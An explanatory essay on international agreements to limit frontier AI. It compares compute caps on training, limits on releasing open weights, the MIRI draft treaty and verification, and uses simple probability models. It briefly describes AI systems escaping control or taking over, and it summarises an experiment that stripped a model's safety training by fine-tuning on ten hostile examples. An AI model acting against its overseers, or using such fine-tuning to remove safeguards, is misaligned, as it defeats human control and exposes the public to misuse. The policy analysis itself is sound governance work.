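# Training outside an AI agreement or released model weights: which lets dangerous capability escape, and how many states must join

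## How an agreement can be escaped: training outside it and released weights

An international agreement on frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI systems of the day, would be a treaty or something close to one in which states commit to holding those systems back. States have made similar agreements about nuclear weapons, biological weapons and chemicals that damage the ozone layer. No such agreement yet covers frontier AI, though several have been proposed. The concerns behind these proposals are misuse, in which people deliberately use a model to cause harm, and loss of control, in which an AI system causes harm by acting against the intentions of those responsible for it and they cannot stop or correct it.

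Most proposals work by limiting compute, the processing power used to train or run a model. Training compute is measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley. It would have states ban every training run above 10^24 FLOP and monitor every run between 10^22 and 10^24. Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities; that many cost about $500,000 in 2025. States would also restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable. The training cap is low by current standards. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, two models from 2025 that anyone can download, took roughly 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP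 to train, so it is too late to prevent models that capable. The draft would let people keep using existing models.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a simpler version, a cap on training compute that includes the NATO countries and China. Some states outside the agreement can also build frontier AI, but have much less capacity to do so. A state that has joined an agreement is a party, and one that has not is a non-party. Breadth is the number of states that must take part for the agreement to work. A treaty can contain several duties that may each need a different number of states, so it makes little sense to give one breadth for the whole agreement. A ban on enormous training runs might hold for a while with a handful of members, but a ban on using a model that is already on thousands of hard drives would need nearly every state.

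A trained model is stored as a file of weights, the numbers it learns in training, and whoever holds the weights can run the model. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the weights of the leading open models at around one terabyte, which fits on a hard drive. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and offers access only through its own or its partners' services. Anyone may download, modify and run the weights of an open-weight model, even if the developer keeps the training data and code private (which is why most such models are not "open source" in the programmers' sense). The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use, through chat applications and paid programming interfaces, to full publication of weights, data and code. Release here means deliberate publication of the weights,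 as opposed to a leak, which is unplanned.

### From training to use

A dangerous capability passes through several stages before it reaches someone who might use it to do harm, and an agreement could try to stop it at any stage.

Training is the hardest stage to hide. Barnett says a frontier model may need 10,000 or even 100,000 GPUs, the specialised chips used to train and run AI, and few countries have close to that many. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites estimates that the United States holds roughly three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China about 15%. A cap on training could therefore begin with those two countries, and Barnett, who co-wrote the draft treaty, thinks it plausible that each would bring in its allies.

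Finke imagines a state outside the agreement that starts far behind, then buys enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. Meanwhile, the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling, by between 3 and 60 times a year in the estimates that Barnett collects. At those rates, a hundredfold fall takes between just under 14 months and a little over four years. As the requirement falls, more states can reach that capability, so a training cap must cover more states over time even if no government changes its mind. Scher and colleagues want every country covered from the start, because they think that if only the cautious stop, the others will carry on.

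The weights must then be released. Preventing this requires compliance from the developers who hold the weights and the states with authority over those developers. Releasing weights is far easier than training a model, and one company can do it in a day but cannot undo it. Bengio and colleagues point out that hosting sites such as Hugging Face, where developers publish most open models, can delete a model to deter casual users, but a determined person will find a copy stored or posted elsewhere. If a developer shares weights with a small group, Barnett thinks the authorities might still be able to halt the spread, though they would struggle to verify that nobody had made another copy. Once thousands of strangers have downloaded the weights, the authorities can no longer stop them from spreading.

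A single state that doesn't enforce a limit on release can undo it. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) observe in *Beyond the Binary* that one company can freely publish, after minimal evaluation, a model that another company would consider too dangerous to release openly. The limit would therefore have to cover every state with a developer near the frontier. That may be more states than are now at the frontier itself, but fewer than could one day run a released model. Leaks and thefts need a different duty, because developers don't choose them. Parties would have to make their own developers guard the weights. A state could in principle do that alone, but its effort would be wasted if a rival's laboratory were careless with an equally capable model. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025.

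Anyone who has the weights can then change them. Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, costs far less than training one from the start. People use it for harmless purposes, such as teaching a model a minority language or the conventions of medical notes, but it can also remove safeguards. Gomes describes an experiment in which Qi and colleagues undid the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, with ten hostile training examples at a cost of less than $0.20. They used the fine-tuning service that the model's own developer sold, and the same method worked on the open-weight Llama-2. The seller of a fine-tuning service can inspect the job, refuse the customer or withdraw the service. After an open release, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the developer's usage policy as "a document, not a control", because the developer can no longer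 block a user's fine-tuning in these ways.

A treaty could hardly control fine-tuning of released weights. The draft by Scher and colleagues counts fine-tuning as training but does not restrict runs below 10^22 FLOP, and fine-tuning on ten examples uses many orders of magnitude less. To detect it, states would have to monitor everyone who has a copy of the weights and a few good chips.

The last stage is inference, which means running the trained model. A model that took tens of thousands of GPUs to train can run on a few, and some models need only one. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, notes that the larger of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models runs on a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. The draft treaty sets a limit of 16 H100s, which have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total. The leading open models take up about 1,000, so a person could run one of the best of them and still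 be under the limit. The limit makes sense for its purpose, which is to restrict training. Scher and colleagues say that if a model dangerous to run already existed, governments would also need controls on inference, and that these would have to be more invasive.

Existing law offers no model for controls on inference. Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) found that the European Union's AI Act, the American executive order of 2023 (since revoked) and Britain's voluntary guidance all set obligations by training compute and attached none to inference. Rules on inference would have to bind cloud companies, the firms that build products on a model, and perhaps users. Gomes reports that 39 countries host public cloud regions and that 30 of those offer GPUs, which gives a rough minimum for how many countries a rule on hosts would have to cover. Covering privately owned machines would make that number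 much higher.

The number of states that must comply tends to grow at each stage, from a few at training to nearly all at inference. This is Barnett's main reason for stopping dangerous models before anyone trains them.

It also shows that an open release by a non-party takes two steps. The non-party's developers must train the model beyond the reach of the agreement, and then someone must publish the weights. After the first step, only one state, or one company in it, has the capability. That may be very bad, especially if the danger is loss of control, which does not require many users. But the parties know whom to bargain with or sanction, and the state may have its own reasons for keeping the model from its enemies. After the second step, anyone can get the model, including people no government can negotiate with. A developer in a party state can skip the first step if the agreement allows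 it to train the model and does not restrict release.

### Which channel is the main one

People often talk past one another about whether outside training or open release is the greater threat, because each side can point to real cases. A small calculation makes the disagreement more exact. Commey treats the ways an actor might obtain a capability as competing risks, a method statisticians use for causes of death, and the same method works for an agreement as a whole.

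Suppose that each channel produces escapes at a constant yearly rate, written λ. A channel with a rate of 0.2 then takes five years on average. The chance that it has produced nothing by time t is e^(−λt). If the channels are independent, the chance that none of them has produced anything is the product of the separate chances, and multiplying exponentials adds their exponents:

e^(−λ₁t) × e^(−λ₂t) × e^(−λ₃t) = e^(−(λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃)t)

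The right-hand side describes a single channel whose rate is the sum of the individual rates. So the mean wait for the first escape is 1 divided by that sum, and the chance that it happens through a particular channel is that channel's rate divided by the sum.

In an invented example, dangerous capability escapes at a rate of 0.2 a year through training outside the agreement, 1.0 through released weights and 0.1 through leaks, including theft, for a total of 1.3. Release would then account for 77% of first escapes, outside training for 15% and leaks for 8%. The table shows the effect of closing channels completely.

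| Channel closed (invented rates) | Sum of remaining rates | Mean wait for first escape | Chance of an escape within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | about 9 months | 73% |
| Leaks | 1.2 | 10 months | 70% |
| Outside training | 1.1 | about 11 months | 67% |
| Release | 0.3 | about 3.3 years | 26% |
| Release and outside training | 0.1 | 10 years | 10% |

On these figures, ending all outside training while release continues would gain the parties less than two months, whereas ending release would gain them more than two and a half years. Once release has ended, outside training is the fastest channel left, and closing it then triples the wait (bottom row). Work on a slow channel therefore gains very little time while a fast one is open and a good deal afterwards, so the figures bear on the order in which to close the channels as much as on their importance.

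The rates are the obvious weakness here. A release rate of 1.0 is plausible, because Bengio and colleagues put the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best open ones. But nobody has measured a rate for training outside an agreement, because no such agreement exists. Commey says the rates used for how quickly attackers and defenders find a substitute for a withheld model are illustrative assumptions.

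The more serious problem is that the channels depend on one another. The example fits a case in which the released models come from developers inside the agreement. If they all came instead from a non-party whose developers publish each model as soon as they have trained it, and the other invented rates stayed the same, the sum would still be 1.3. But every release would also be an instance of outside training, so if the parties could stop outside training, only leaks would remain and the mean wait would be ten years. Persuading the same developers to keep their weights private would not delay the first escape, since their state would have the model anyway. It would only keep the capability from everyone else. The same rates can therefore support opposite priorities, depending on where the publishers live.

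Outside training and release are linked in other ways. Commey's formula assumes there are no common shocks, meaning events that speed up several channels at once, but a cheaper training method would be one. Release also helps outside training, because a non-party can fine-tune downloaded weights or use distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another. Barnett lists the development of a dangerous model among the direct causes of its release. The rates are surely not constant either, since chips spread and training gets cheaper.

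The sum also leaves out harm. It counts an escape into one state's laboratory the same as an escape onto the public internet. At the invented rates, release happens five times as often as outside training, so outside training is the greater danger only if one case of it does more than five times the damage of one release. Someone who expects a secret state project to lose control of its system may well believe that, but someone who worries about amateurs with biological weapons will not, because release gives amateurs almost all of the capability and they have hardly any other way to get it. For this reason, Commey's welfare model of withholding release gives each group of users its own weight.

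The main positions on what an agreement should do differ over these rates and harms, and over whom a treaty can bind. Scher and colleagues, with Barnett, would stop dangerous training everywhere, because a single state that continues can undo the restraint of all the others. A second position is to limit release in the few states whose companies build near-frontier models, since most of the weights come from there. Others expect some weights to get out whatever states agree to, and would place duties on everyone who hosts or runs the models. Those who doubt that limits on release can hold at all would put defence first. Some of them, including Gomes, fear that restriction only drives users into unsupervised channels.

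## The case that training outside the agreement matters most

The main reason for putting training first is that a model nobody has trained can't be released, leaked or stolen, so a limit on training that holds prevents every later stage too. The options also get worse as soon as training ends, even if the developer never publishes anything. Suppose a state trains a dangerous model, then changes its mind and deletes the weights. Barnett argues that it may have no way to prove the deletion to other states. Ordinary training leaves copies of the weights on many chips and in saved snapshots, and a developer could take a copy out of its own data centre more easily than any thief could. Rivals would have to assume that a copy survived, and would want to monitor the developer's chips from then on.

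Limiting training also requires the fewest governments, since the United States and China could stop most of it between them. The rest of the case depends on which harm one fears most. A government that wants the best AI system to dominate its rivals has no reason to put the weights online, so a limit on release would not affect it. A limit on release may also do little to prevent loss of control. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a 2026 Astral Codex Ten blog post, says the best closed models have stayed about six months ahead of the best open ones for several years. It argues that if the closed systems were safe and an open one were not, the world would have those six months to prepare, which limits the threat of a takeover by an open model. The post also concedes that nobody yet knows how to make such systems safe, and it expresses more worry about people misusing open models. Its argument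 supports putting training first only for readers who fear a takeover or a hostile state more than they fear criminals and terrorists.

### The MIRI draft agreement

The draft by Scher and colleagues, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025, is the most detailed plan built on this view. It is meant to prevent artificial superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. MIRI's researchers think building such a system with present methods would probably kill everyone, and they want a halt that could last for decades. Under the draft, the United States and China would form an Executive Council that acts only by consensus, and each could veto the decisions of a technical body that tracks chips and runs inspections.

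The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and sets strict rules for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. An American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the facility, must approve each of these smaller runs in writing, and the developer may use only methods on an approved list. The limit of 16 H100s outside monitored facilities is meant to slow cheating. At half their peak speed, 16 of these chips perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so they would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24.

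Scher and colleagues set a lower limit on post-training (10^23 FLOP) than on a model's main training run. Post-training is any training after the main run, and they count all further training of models that predate the agreement as post-training. By their estimate, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP by the middle of 2025, and had published the weights of many of them. They concede that governments cannot feasibly stop people from using these models, but think that governments can prevent large modifications. They devote none of the agreement's fifteen articles to the publication of weights, because they expect the limits on training to leave nothing dangerous to publish.

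The draft is much harsher towards states that stay outside. Parties would normally refuse to sell them AI chips or the machines that make them. A non-party could still rent chips in a party's data centre, where inspectors would check how it used them, though Scher and colleagues say that parties could forbid this too. Every party must assist, or at least not impede, reasonable efforts to stop non-parties from developing superintelligence. If sanctions and diplomacy fail, a party may sabotage a project by cyber attack, seize its chips or, as a last resort, bomb the facility. Parties agree in advance not to treat such an attack as aggression, but non-parties have not agreed to this, and attacking one that had nuclear weapons could start the kind of war that the agreement is partly meant to avoid.

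States could leave with twelve months' notice, but they would have to give up or disable their large chip clusters first.

In a November 2025 post on non-party states, MIRI says that adherence should ideally at least equal that of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191 parties. That would be remarkable for an AI treaty, but by MIRI's own reasoning it might not be enough. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the nuclear treaty and acquired nuclear weapons, while North Korea signed and then withdrew. Scher and colleagues credit the treaty with limiting the number of nuclear states, but they say that superintelligence must not escape even once. Even with that many members, the agreement would still depend on chip denial and the threat of force against the last few states.

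MIRI thinks this could work because the chip supply chain is so narrow. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced processors, only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that print them, and three Korean and American companies dominate the market for the special memory the processors need. If the United States, China and their close allies all joined, outsiders would find it virtually impossible to make state-of-the-art AI chips, and their existing chips would wear out or become obsolete. The coalition would also offer supervised computing power to states that joined and ban imports of AI services from those that didn't.

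Scher and colleagues roughly estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but enforced nothing elsewhere, they estimate that the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. These are guesses based on the gaps between countries in 2025, but they show why Scher and colleagues treat an agreement between the two leaders as a beginning.

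### Amodei's argument about open weights

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, an American company that sells access to closed models, put forward a different version of the view in late July 2026. He was prompted by Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that approached American frontier performance at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. The Trump administration was considering action against Chinese open models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed a letter urging it not to restrict open weights, but Anthropic did not.

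In his statement, Amodei denied that Anthropic had ever wanted a ban, and ranked two dangers. His main fear is that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. He calls the models' openness "irrelevant" to this danger. The most dangerous model might be one that China trained in secret and gave only to its army and security services. His second fear is that people will use AI for cyber or biological attacks, or that the models themselves will have serious alignment problems, pursuing aims their developers did not intend. He thinks open weights may well be riskier in these cases, because developers can hardly monitor their use and cannot withdraw them. But he points out that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would not stop terrorists from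 using them.

He proposes that governments keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, stop chip smuggling, and act against industrial-scale distillation, which he says can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the American frontier but not past it. He also proposes requiring developers to test all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before releasing them.

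Amodei argues for chip controls on the grounds that China cannot train better models than the United States without American chips. He adds that weaker Chinese training would leave fewer dangerous open models beyond the reach of American law. Critics quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* reply that refusing to sell chips mainly helps China's own chip industry grow, and that distillation is a legitimate technique. Others, including White House adviser David Sacks, accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business. Amodei replies that a ban would have protected American AI companies from competition, and he opposes one. But chip controls and action against distillation would also hamper Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so his answer doesn't fully rebut the charge, though the argument for these measures could still be right.

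His claim that openness is irrelevant to the first danger is also too strong. If an American company published the weights of a frontier model, the Chinese army could use it without any of the chips needed to train it. The claim may be true of Chinese models, which the Chinese government can presumably obtain whether or not anyone publishes them.

Amodei only partly holds the view that training matters most, because he also supports mandatory testing before release, which would apply to models trained lawfully inside an agreement. In his statement, he does not say what should happen to a model that fails. If the developer could not then publish its weights, the test would limit release. He says that testing must be global to be effective, with China on board, and he thinks China might agree because AI-assisted biological weapons threaten it as well.

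### Who would have to join

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the draft as a bilateral agreement that other countries would join later. Denying chips to countries outside the agreement needs a few more participants from the start, above all Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea. Taiwan's status makes an ordinary signature difficult, but Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan already lets international inspectors into its nuclear facilities without being a party to the nuclear treaty.

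| Duty | Needed at the start | Needed later |
|---|---|---|
| Cap training and admit inspectors | United States and China | Every state with more than about a hundred advanced AI chips |
| Refuse chips and chipmaking machines to non-parties | Those two, Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea | Any state that learns to make them |
| Restrict research that makes training cheaper | States where the leading researchers work | Any state they might move to |
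| Test capable models before release (Amodei's proposal) | Every state with a developer of such models, including China | Each new state that acquires one |

The cap in the MIRI draft is far below the frontier, where training takes tens of thousands of chips, and this helps explain the top right-hand entry. At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume, 100 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in about four months, and 1,000 would do it in 12 days. At 2025 prices those chips would cost roughly $3 million and $31 million, excluding buildings, power and staff, which a great many states and companies could afford. Scher and colleagues also think that a data centre with 10,000 of these chips would be fairly easy to find, that it is unclear whether one with 1,000 would be, and that one with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. A non-party could therefore pass the cap with a cluster that foreign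 intelligence services might not notice.

One run of that size would not produce a superintelligence. MIRI's cap is low to leave a margin for error, but a cap that low would require nearly every state to join or go without chips. With a cap near the frontier, a handful of states would be enough for a while, but a mistake about where the danger begins could be fatal.

Amodei's version needs fewer members to limit training, because the states that supply chips could carry out the export controls without the consent of China, the main target. MIRI would bring China in as a founding member and use access to supervised chips to attract other states, whereas Amodei would deny China the chips and ask it to cooperate on testing. If his critics are right that denial speeds up the Chinese chip industry, denial will also weaken the supply chain that both plans depend on. Some chips reach China despite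 the controls, and Scher and colleagues think that smugglers have probably taken in between 100,000 and a million H100s.

### Whether compute thresholds would miss capable open models

Training compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Ansari cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos that identifies four ways to reach frontier capability while staying below a compute threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, expand an existing model, or use far more compute than usual when running a model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also lists distillation, and reports that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute of the original training. Most of these methods start from someone else's model, which open weights provide for free.

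The limit on post-training would ban only the heavier runs. Fine-tuning DeepSeek-R1 with 1% of its original training compute would take about 4 × 10^22 FLOP, enough that the developer must seek approval but well below the 10^23 at which the draft forbids the work.

The falling cost of training also forces the thresholds down. Scher and colleagues assume that the cost falls threefold each year, and say the size of cluster that inspectors must monitor would have to shrink at the same rate. A threshold of 16 H100s would then fall to a single chip in about two and a half years, or in eight months at sixtyfold a year, the top of Barnett's range. There may be a deeper problem if each further increase in compute brings a smaller gain in capability. Under that assumption, a mathematical model in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) implies that the advantage of the largest AI models shrinks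 over time, until developers with little money or compute can get close to the frontier.

MIRI's main reply is that the draft also restricts research, including work that makes training much cheaper. Parties would monitor the people able to do such work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could also lower the thresholds immediately for thirty days. Keeping them lower after that would require the Executive Council's agreement.

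*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) gives a second reply, based on how much computing power researchers used to develop the methods behind open frontier models. Researchers have to run experiments to find better algorithms, and some of these involve training large models, so a limit on compute may slow the algorithmic progress that would otherwise make the limit ineffective. Ansari thinks thresholds are no substitute for rules on how people run models, but still considers them a useful first screen.

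These replies make the thresholds more defensible, but they also bring back the problem of release. A new training method can fit in a paper of a few pages, which is much easier to copy than a terabyte of weights and just as hard to recall. If a laboratory in a non-party state published a method that cut the compute needed for training tenfold, every cap would immediately become ten times weaker. MIRI accepts that research outside the coalition could eventually cancel out the coalition's advantage in chips, but expects this to take a state with little compute many years. Nobody has tested that estimate, and the time needed depends heavily on how many good researchers move abroad.

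### Weights that are already public

The other objection is that an agreement on training does nothing about the models people have already downloaded. Scher and colleagues accept this but reply that those models are not dangerous enough to matter. In August 2025 they judged that existing systems did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence just by running. In 2026 Barnett likewise treated existing systems as safe enough to leave in use.

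That may be right about superintelligence, which the MIRI draft is meant to address. It is less reassuring about biological or cyber attacks, where a model far from superhuman could do great harm. The judgement also goes out of date as new open models appear. Kimi K3 came out about eight months after the draft, and the agreement would leave alone every open model released before it takes effect.

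The limit on further training is also easier to enforce against companies than against individuals. Someone with 16 H100s, which the draft lets people keep without monitoring, could reach the post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP in about 73 days. Failing to report the run would break the rules, but no inspector would see it.

MIRI's researchers offer a partial answer outside the fifteen articles. They suggest that, as a step before any agreement, the United States could work with China on standards for open-weight models, to cover risks such as the development of biological weapons. By their account, the two countries would need to start discussing release before they had agreed to limit training.

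## The case for limiting release in the few states that build these models

MIRI's researchers see shared standards for open-weight models as a step towards a cap on training, but such standards could also be a policy of their own. People use open models everywhere, yet almost all the capable ones come from a few companies in a few countries. If those companies kept the weights of dangerous models private, nobody else could download them, and some 190 other governments would not have to do anything. According to China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds*, an essay from the University of California San Diego, the United States and China have about two dozen frontier laboratories, most of them tied to the state. The essay argues that governments can still write rules for a group that small, but may not be able to once commercial networks have grown.

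The economist Scott Barrett explains in Resources' *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods* that ending smallpox required the active cooperation of every country, because any country could harbour the virus. The last endemic case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and if health workers there had failed to isolate the patient and vaccinate his contacts, smallpox would still exist. A release limit can also fail because of a single state, but only states with a capable developer can break it, and for the moment there are few of those.

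### What the proposals would require

In The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (June 2026), Kristy Loke, who researches Chinese AI policy, and Stephen Casper, a computer scientist, argue for American and Chinese coordination. They say both governments want a thriving open-model industry, and a disaster involving an open model would turn the public in both countries against it. They would begin with a technical working group that met regularly to compare concerns and practices, which would not require a treaty. If that went well, the two sides could write shared standards for high-risk open-weight models, and later perhaps agree on capabilities that no developer should release or even build.

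Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, describe in more detail what such standards might contain. Developers would have to show that a model is safe before releasing it openly. Government AI safety institutes would set risk thresholds and publish methods for testing models against specific threats, with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. Most models would stay open, and developers would not have to withdraw existing ones that pass a credible test. A model that crossed a threshold but had clear scientific value would go only to verified researchers, much as UK Biobank shares its medical data. Others could work with it in a sandbox, an environment that lets people use a model without access to the weights. If no form of release were safe, the developer would not release the model.

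| Duty | Loke and Casper | Özcan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Test before release | Shared standards for high-risk open models, once a working group has compared practices | Tests against specific threats, using published methods |
| Capability thresholds | Possible later, for open and closed models | Central to the scheme, since they decide how openly a developer may share a model |
| Staged access | Not proposed | Open download, verified researchers, sandbox or no release |
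| Security of unreleased weights | Not proposed | Security standards for researchers who receive copies |

Security is the least developed part of both proposals. Other plans combine it with limits on release. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a MIRI research agenda, lists export controls, security requirements and restrictions on open source as measures that states could coordinate. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) treats company security and norms on releasing weights as a second line of defence behind control of chips, but says company security is unlikely to stop a well-resourced state.

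The threshold is the hardest duty to define. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it fine-tuned one to do malicious tasks and concluded that the model was not substantially more dangerous than those already available. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the larger model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on tests of practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting, and that other leading open models did about as well. Comparing a new model with those already available was a reasonable way for one company to decide, but as a shared rule it would keep loosening, because each release would raise the level of danger that developers accepted in the next.

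A shared limit therefore needs a threshold that doesn't move when somebody publishes a stronger model. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that releasing the weights of a model capable of creating weapons of mass destruction would be irresponsible, and that capability could serve as the threshold. The limit would need a margin for error, because outsiders can improve a model after its release and bring out abilities that the tests missed.

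A limit on release also needs institutions that can act on test results. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that neither the United States nor China has one institution clearly in charge of evaluating models and deciding on their release. Lee and Hedlin's *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* puts the annual budget of the main American testing centre at $15 million, against nearly $90 million for its British counterpart, and says that China has no central equivalent. More money and a clear mandate would fix much of this, but until then the two states would lack the staff to run a limit on release.

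### Checking a release limit and checking a training cap

To verify a cap on training, inspectors have to check that the computing a state declares complies with the rules, and that the state has no undeclared computing, perhaps in a hidden data centre or in many small collections of chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes six overlapping layers of checks. One uses functions built into the chips, two use external devices that monitor them, and the other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence services. States would need much of this equipment and access inside a rival's territory.

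A limit on release is far easier to verify than a limit on training. Loke and Casper point out that researchers anywhere can download an open-weight model and test it against the agreed standard, with no need for special infrastructure or blind trust between governments. Finke assumes that the parties could not switch off each other's chips, and concludes that the main reason to comply would be the damage a violation did to a state's reputation. That damage depends on other states learning of the violation, which they could easily do if a company published the weights under its own name.

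Inspectors who find a forbidden training run halfway through can have it stopped before the dangerous model exists, but they cannot undo a forbidden release, even if they discover it within the hour. A monitoring system that caught only half of all forbidden runs in time would therefore prevent that half directly, whereas one that caught every forbidden release would prevent releases only by deterrence.

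Releases are also harder to deter than their visibility suggests. A government could have weights published anonymously and call the release a leak, and a company close to bankruptcy may not care much about its country's standing. A state could pass weights privately to an ally, leaving nothing online for researchers to find.

Checking models before release would solve this, but the weights are still private at that stage, so a foreign tester would need access to an unreleased model. That brings back the problem of trust that open weights seemed to avoid. So far the US and Chinese governments plan only to exchange pre-release testing methods and alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

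Foreign researchers may be able to get partly round this. Companies tend to publish open models in series, so researchers could test each one and warn the developer's government when the next seemed likely to cross the threshold. This would work only if capability rose in fairly small steps and the threshold was well above the latest release.

### The weakest-link sum

A shared limit would probably last longer if fewer states could break it. Suppose, for illustration, that each state capable of building a dangerous model has a 0.9 probability of keeping the limit for a year, independently of the others. The probability that all n states keep it is then 0.9ⁿ, which is 0.81 for two states, 0.59 for five and 0.35 for ten.

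| Capable states | Limit holds everywhere for a year | Mean wait for the first breach | Lowest and highest possible chance if states influence each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.81 | 4.7 years | 0.80 to 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 1.9 years | 0.50 to 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.35 | about 11 months | 0 to 0.90 |

The wait until a release comes from the formula for competing channels, in which each state adds about 0.105 to the yearly rate. Adding years lowers the chance that the limit holds in the same way as adding states. Two states have a 0.35 chance of keeping it for five years, the same as ten states for one year.

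The last column shows the results without the assumption that states act independently. If no two states ever broke the limit in the same year, their chances of a breach would add up, and with ten states a breach would be certain every year. If all ten always broke it together, the chance of a year without a breach would be 0.9, the same as for one state. Real states would fall somewhere between. A change in technology or political mood might push several towards release at once, but a company might also publish because its rivals had stopped. The link between states' breaches hardly affects the result with two states, but with ten it matters more than any other input. Nobody has evidence that would settle how strong that link is.

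The 0.9 is also an invented figure. A state keeps the limit only if every developer in it does, so in a country with 12 laboratories, each would have to comply with a probability of about 0.991 for the country to reach 0.9. Clear laws and serious penalties would make compliance more likely, but governments may not have the power to impose them. NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, part of a 2024 US government report, records the argument that the US constitution protects the publication of weights as speech. Companies are also less likely to comply if they expect profit or prestige from a release.

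Well-meaning developers can break a limit by misjudging a model. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes cases where any one of several people could take a step that affects everyone, and each acts on an honest but imperfect estimate of its value. If each independently has probability p of wrongly approving a harmful step, the chance that at least one of N people takes it is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

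In one of their examples, the true value of the step is −1, and each person's error in estimating it follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Any one person then has about a 16% chance of thinking the step worthwhile. With four people, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is about 50%.

This is a reason to share testing even if nobody cheats. If the four people averaged their estimates and all followed the result, the standard deviation of the error would halve, and the chance of going ahead would drop from about 50% to 2%. The gain would be smaller for AI developers, because they rely on many of the same tests and so their errors are not independent. Bostrom and colleagues also assume that everyone cares only about the common good, which is a favorable assumption about companies competing for customers.

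The same mathematics is an argument against requiring every member to approve each release. Any member could then block a harmless and useful model by overestimating its danger, and this would happen more often with more members. Majority voting would avoid that, though it is hard to imagine the United States or China accepting a majority decision to release a model it considered dangerous.

In this calculation, n counts every state that could publish a dangerous model, whether or not it has joined, so the much worse result for ten states than for two does not favour small agreements. If two of five capable states join and each keeps the limit with probability 0.9, while each of the other three has an even chance of publishing, the limit survives the year with probability 0.10. If all five join and each reaches 0.9, the probability is 0.59. Every capable state left outside makes the result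 worse, so the agreement can be small only while few states are capable.

### The next entrant

The obvious objection is that a company in another country will publish whatever the members withhold. NTIA's report acknowledges that if other countries that can build such models, now or in future, don't restrict release, the risks will persist whatever the United States does. It adds that restrictions might push investment and researchers towards more permissive countries. If so, the limit would help those countries develop and release the kind of models it was meant to keep from being published.

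The competitor's models would also be in demand. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) cites an estimate that Chinese open models account for more than a third of business use through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. If Chinese and American companies stopped publishing their strongest models, the first outsider to publish one could win much of that business. France is a plausible candidate because its leading developer, Mistral, has committed to open weights and presents them as a way for the country to gain independence in AI.

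Firms have already undercut each other's caution. Özcan and colleagues describe in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* how DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks of OpenAI's gpt-oss, without presenting comparable tests. They may have judged the releases safe, but nobody outside could check their reasoning. Both companies are Chinese, so an agreement between the United States and China would have covered all three developers, though not a fourth in France.

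Bostrom and colleagues give an older example. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each had chosen to keep the secret. Then the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed that nuclear secrecy shielded policy from public scrutiny. The comparison overstates the danger that private groups would undermine governments' restraint on AI, since a few journalists who can work out an idea would still need a great many chips to reproduce the weights of a frontier model.

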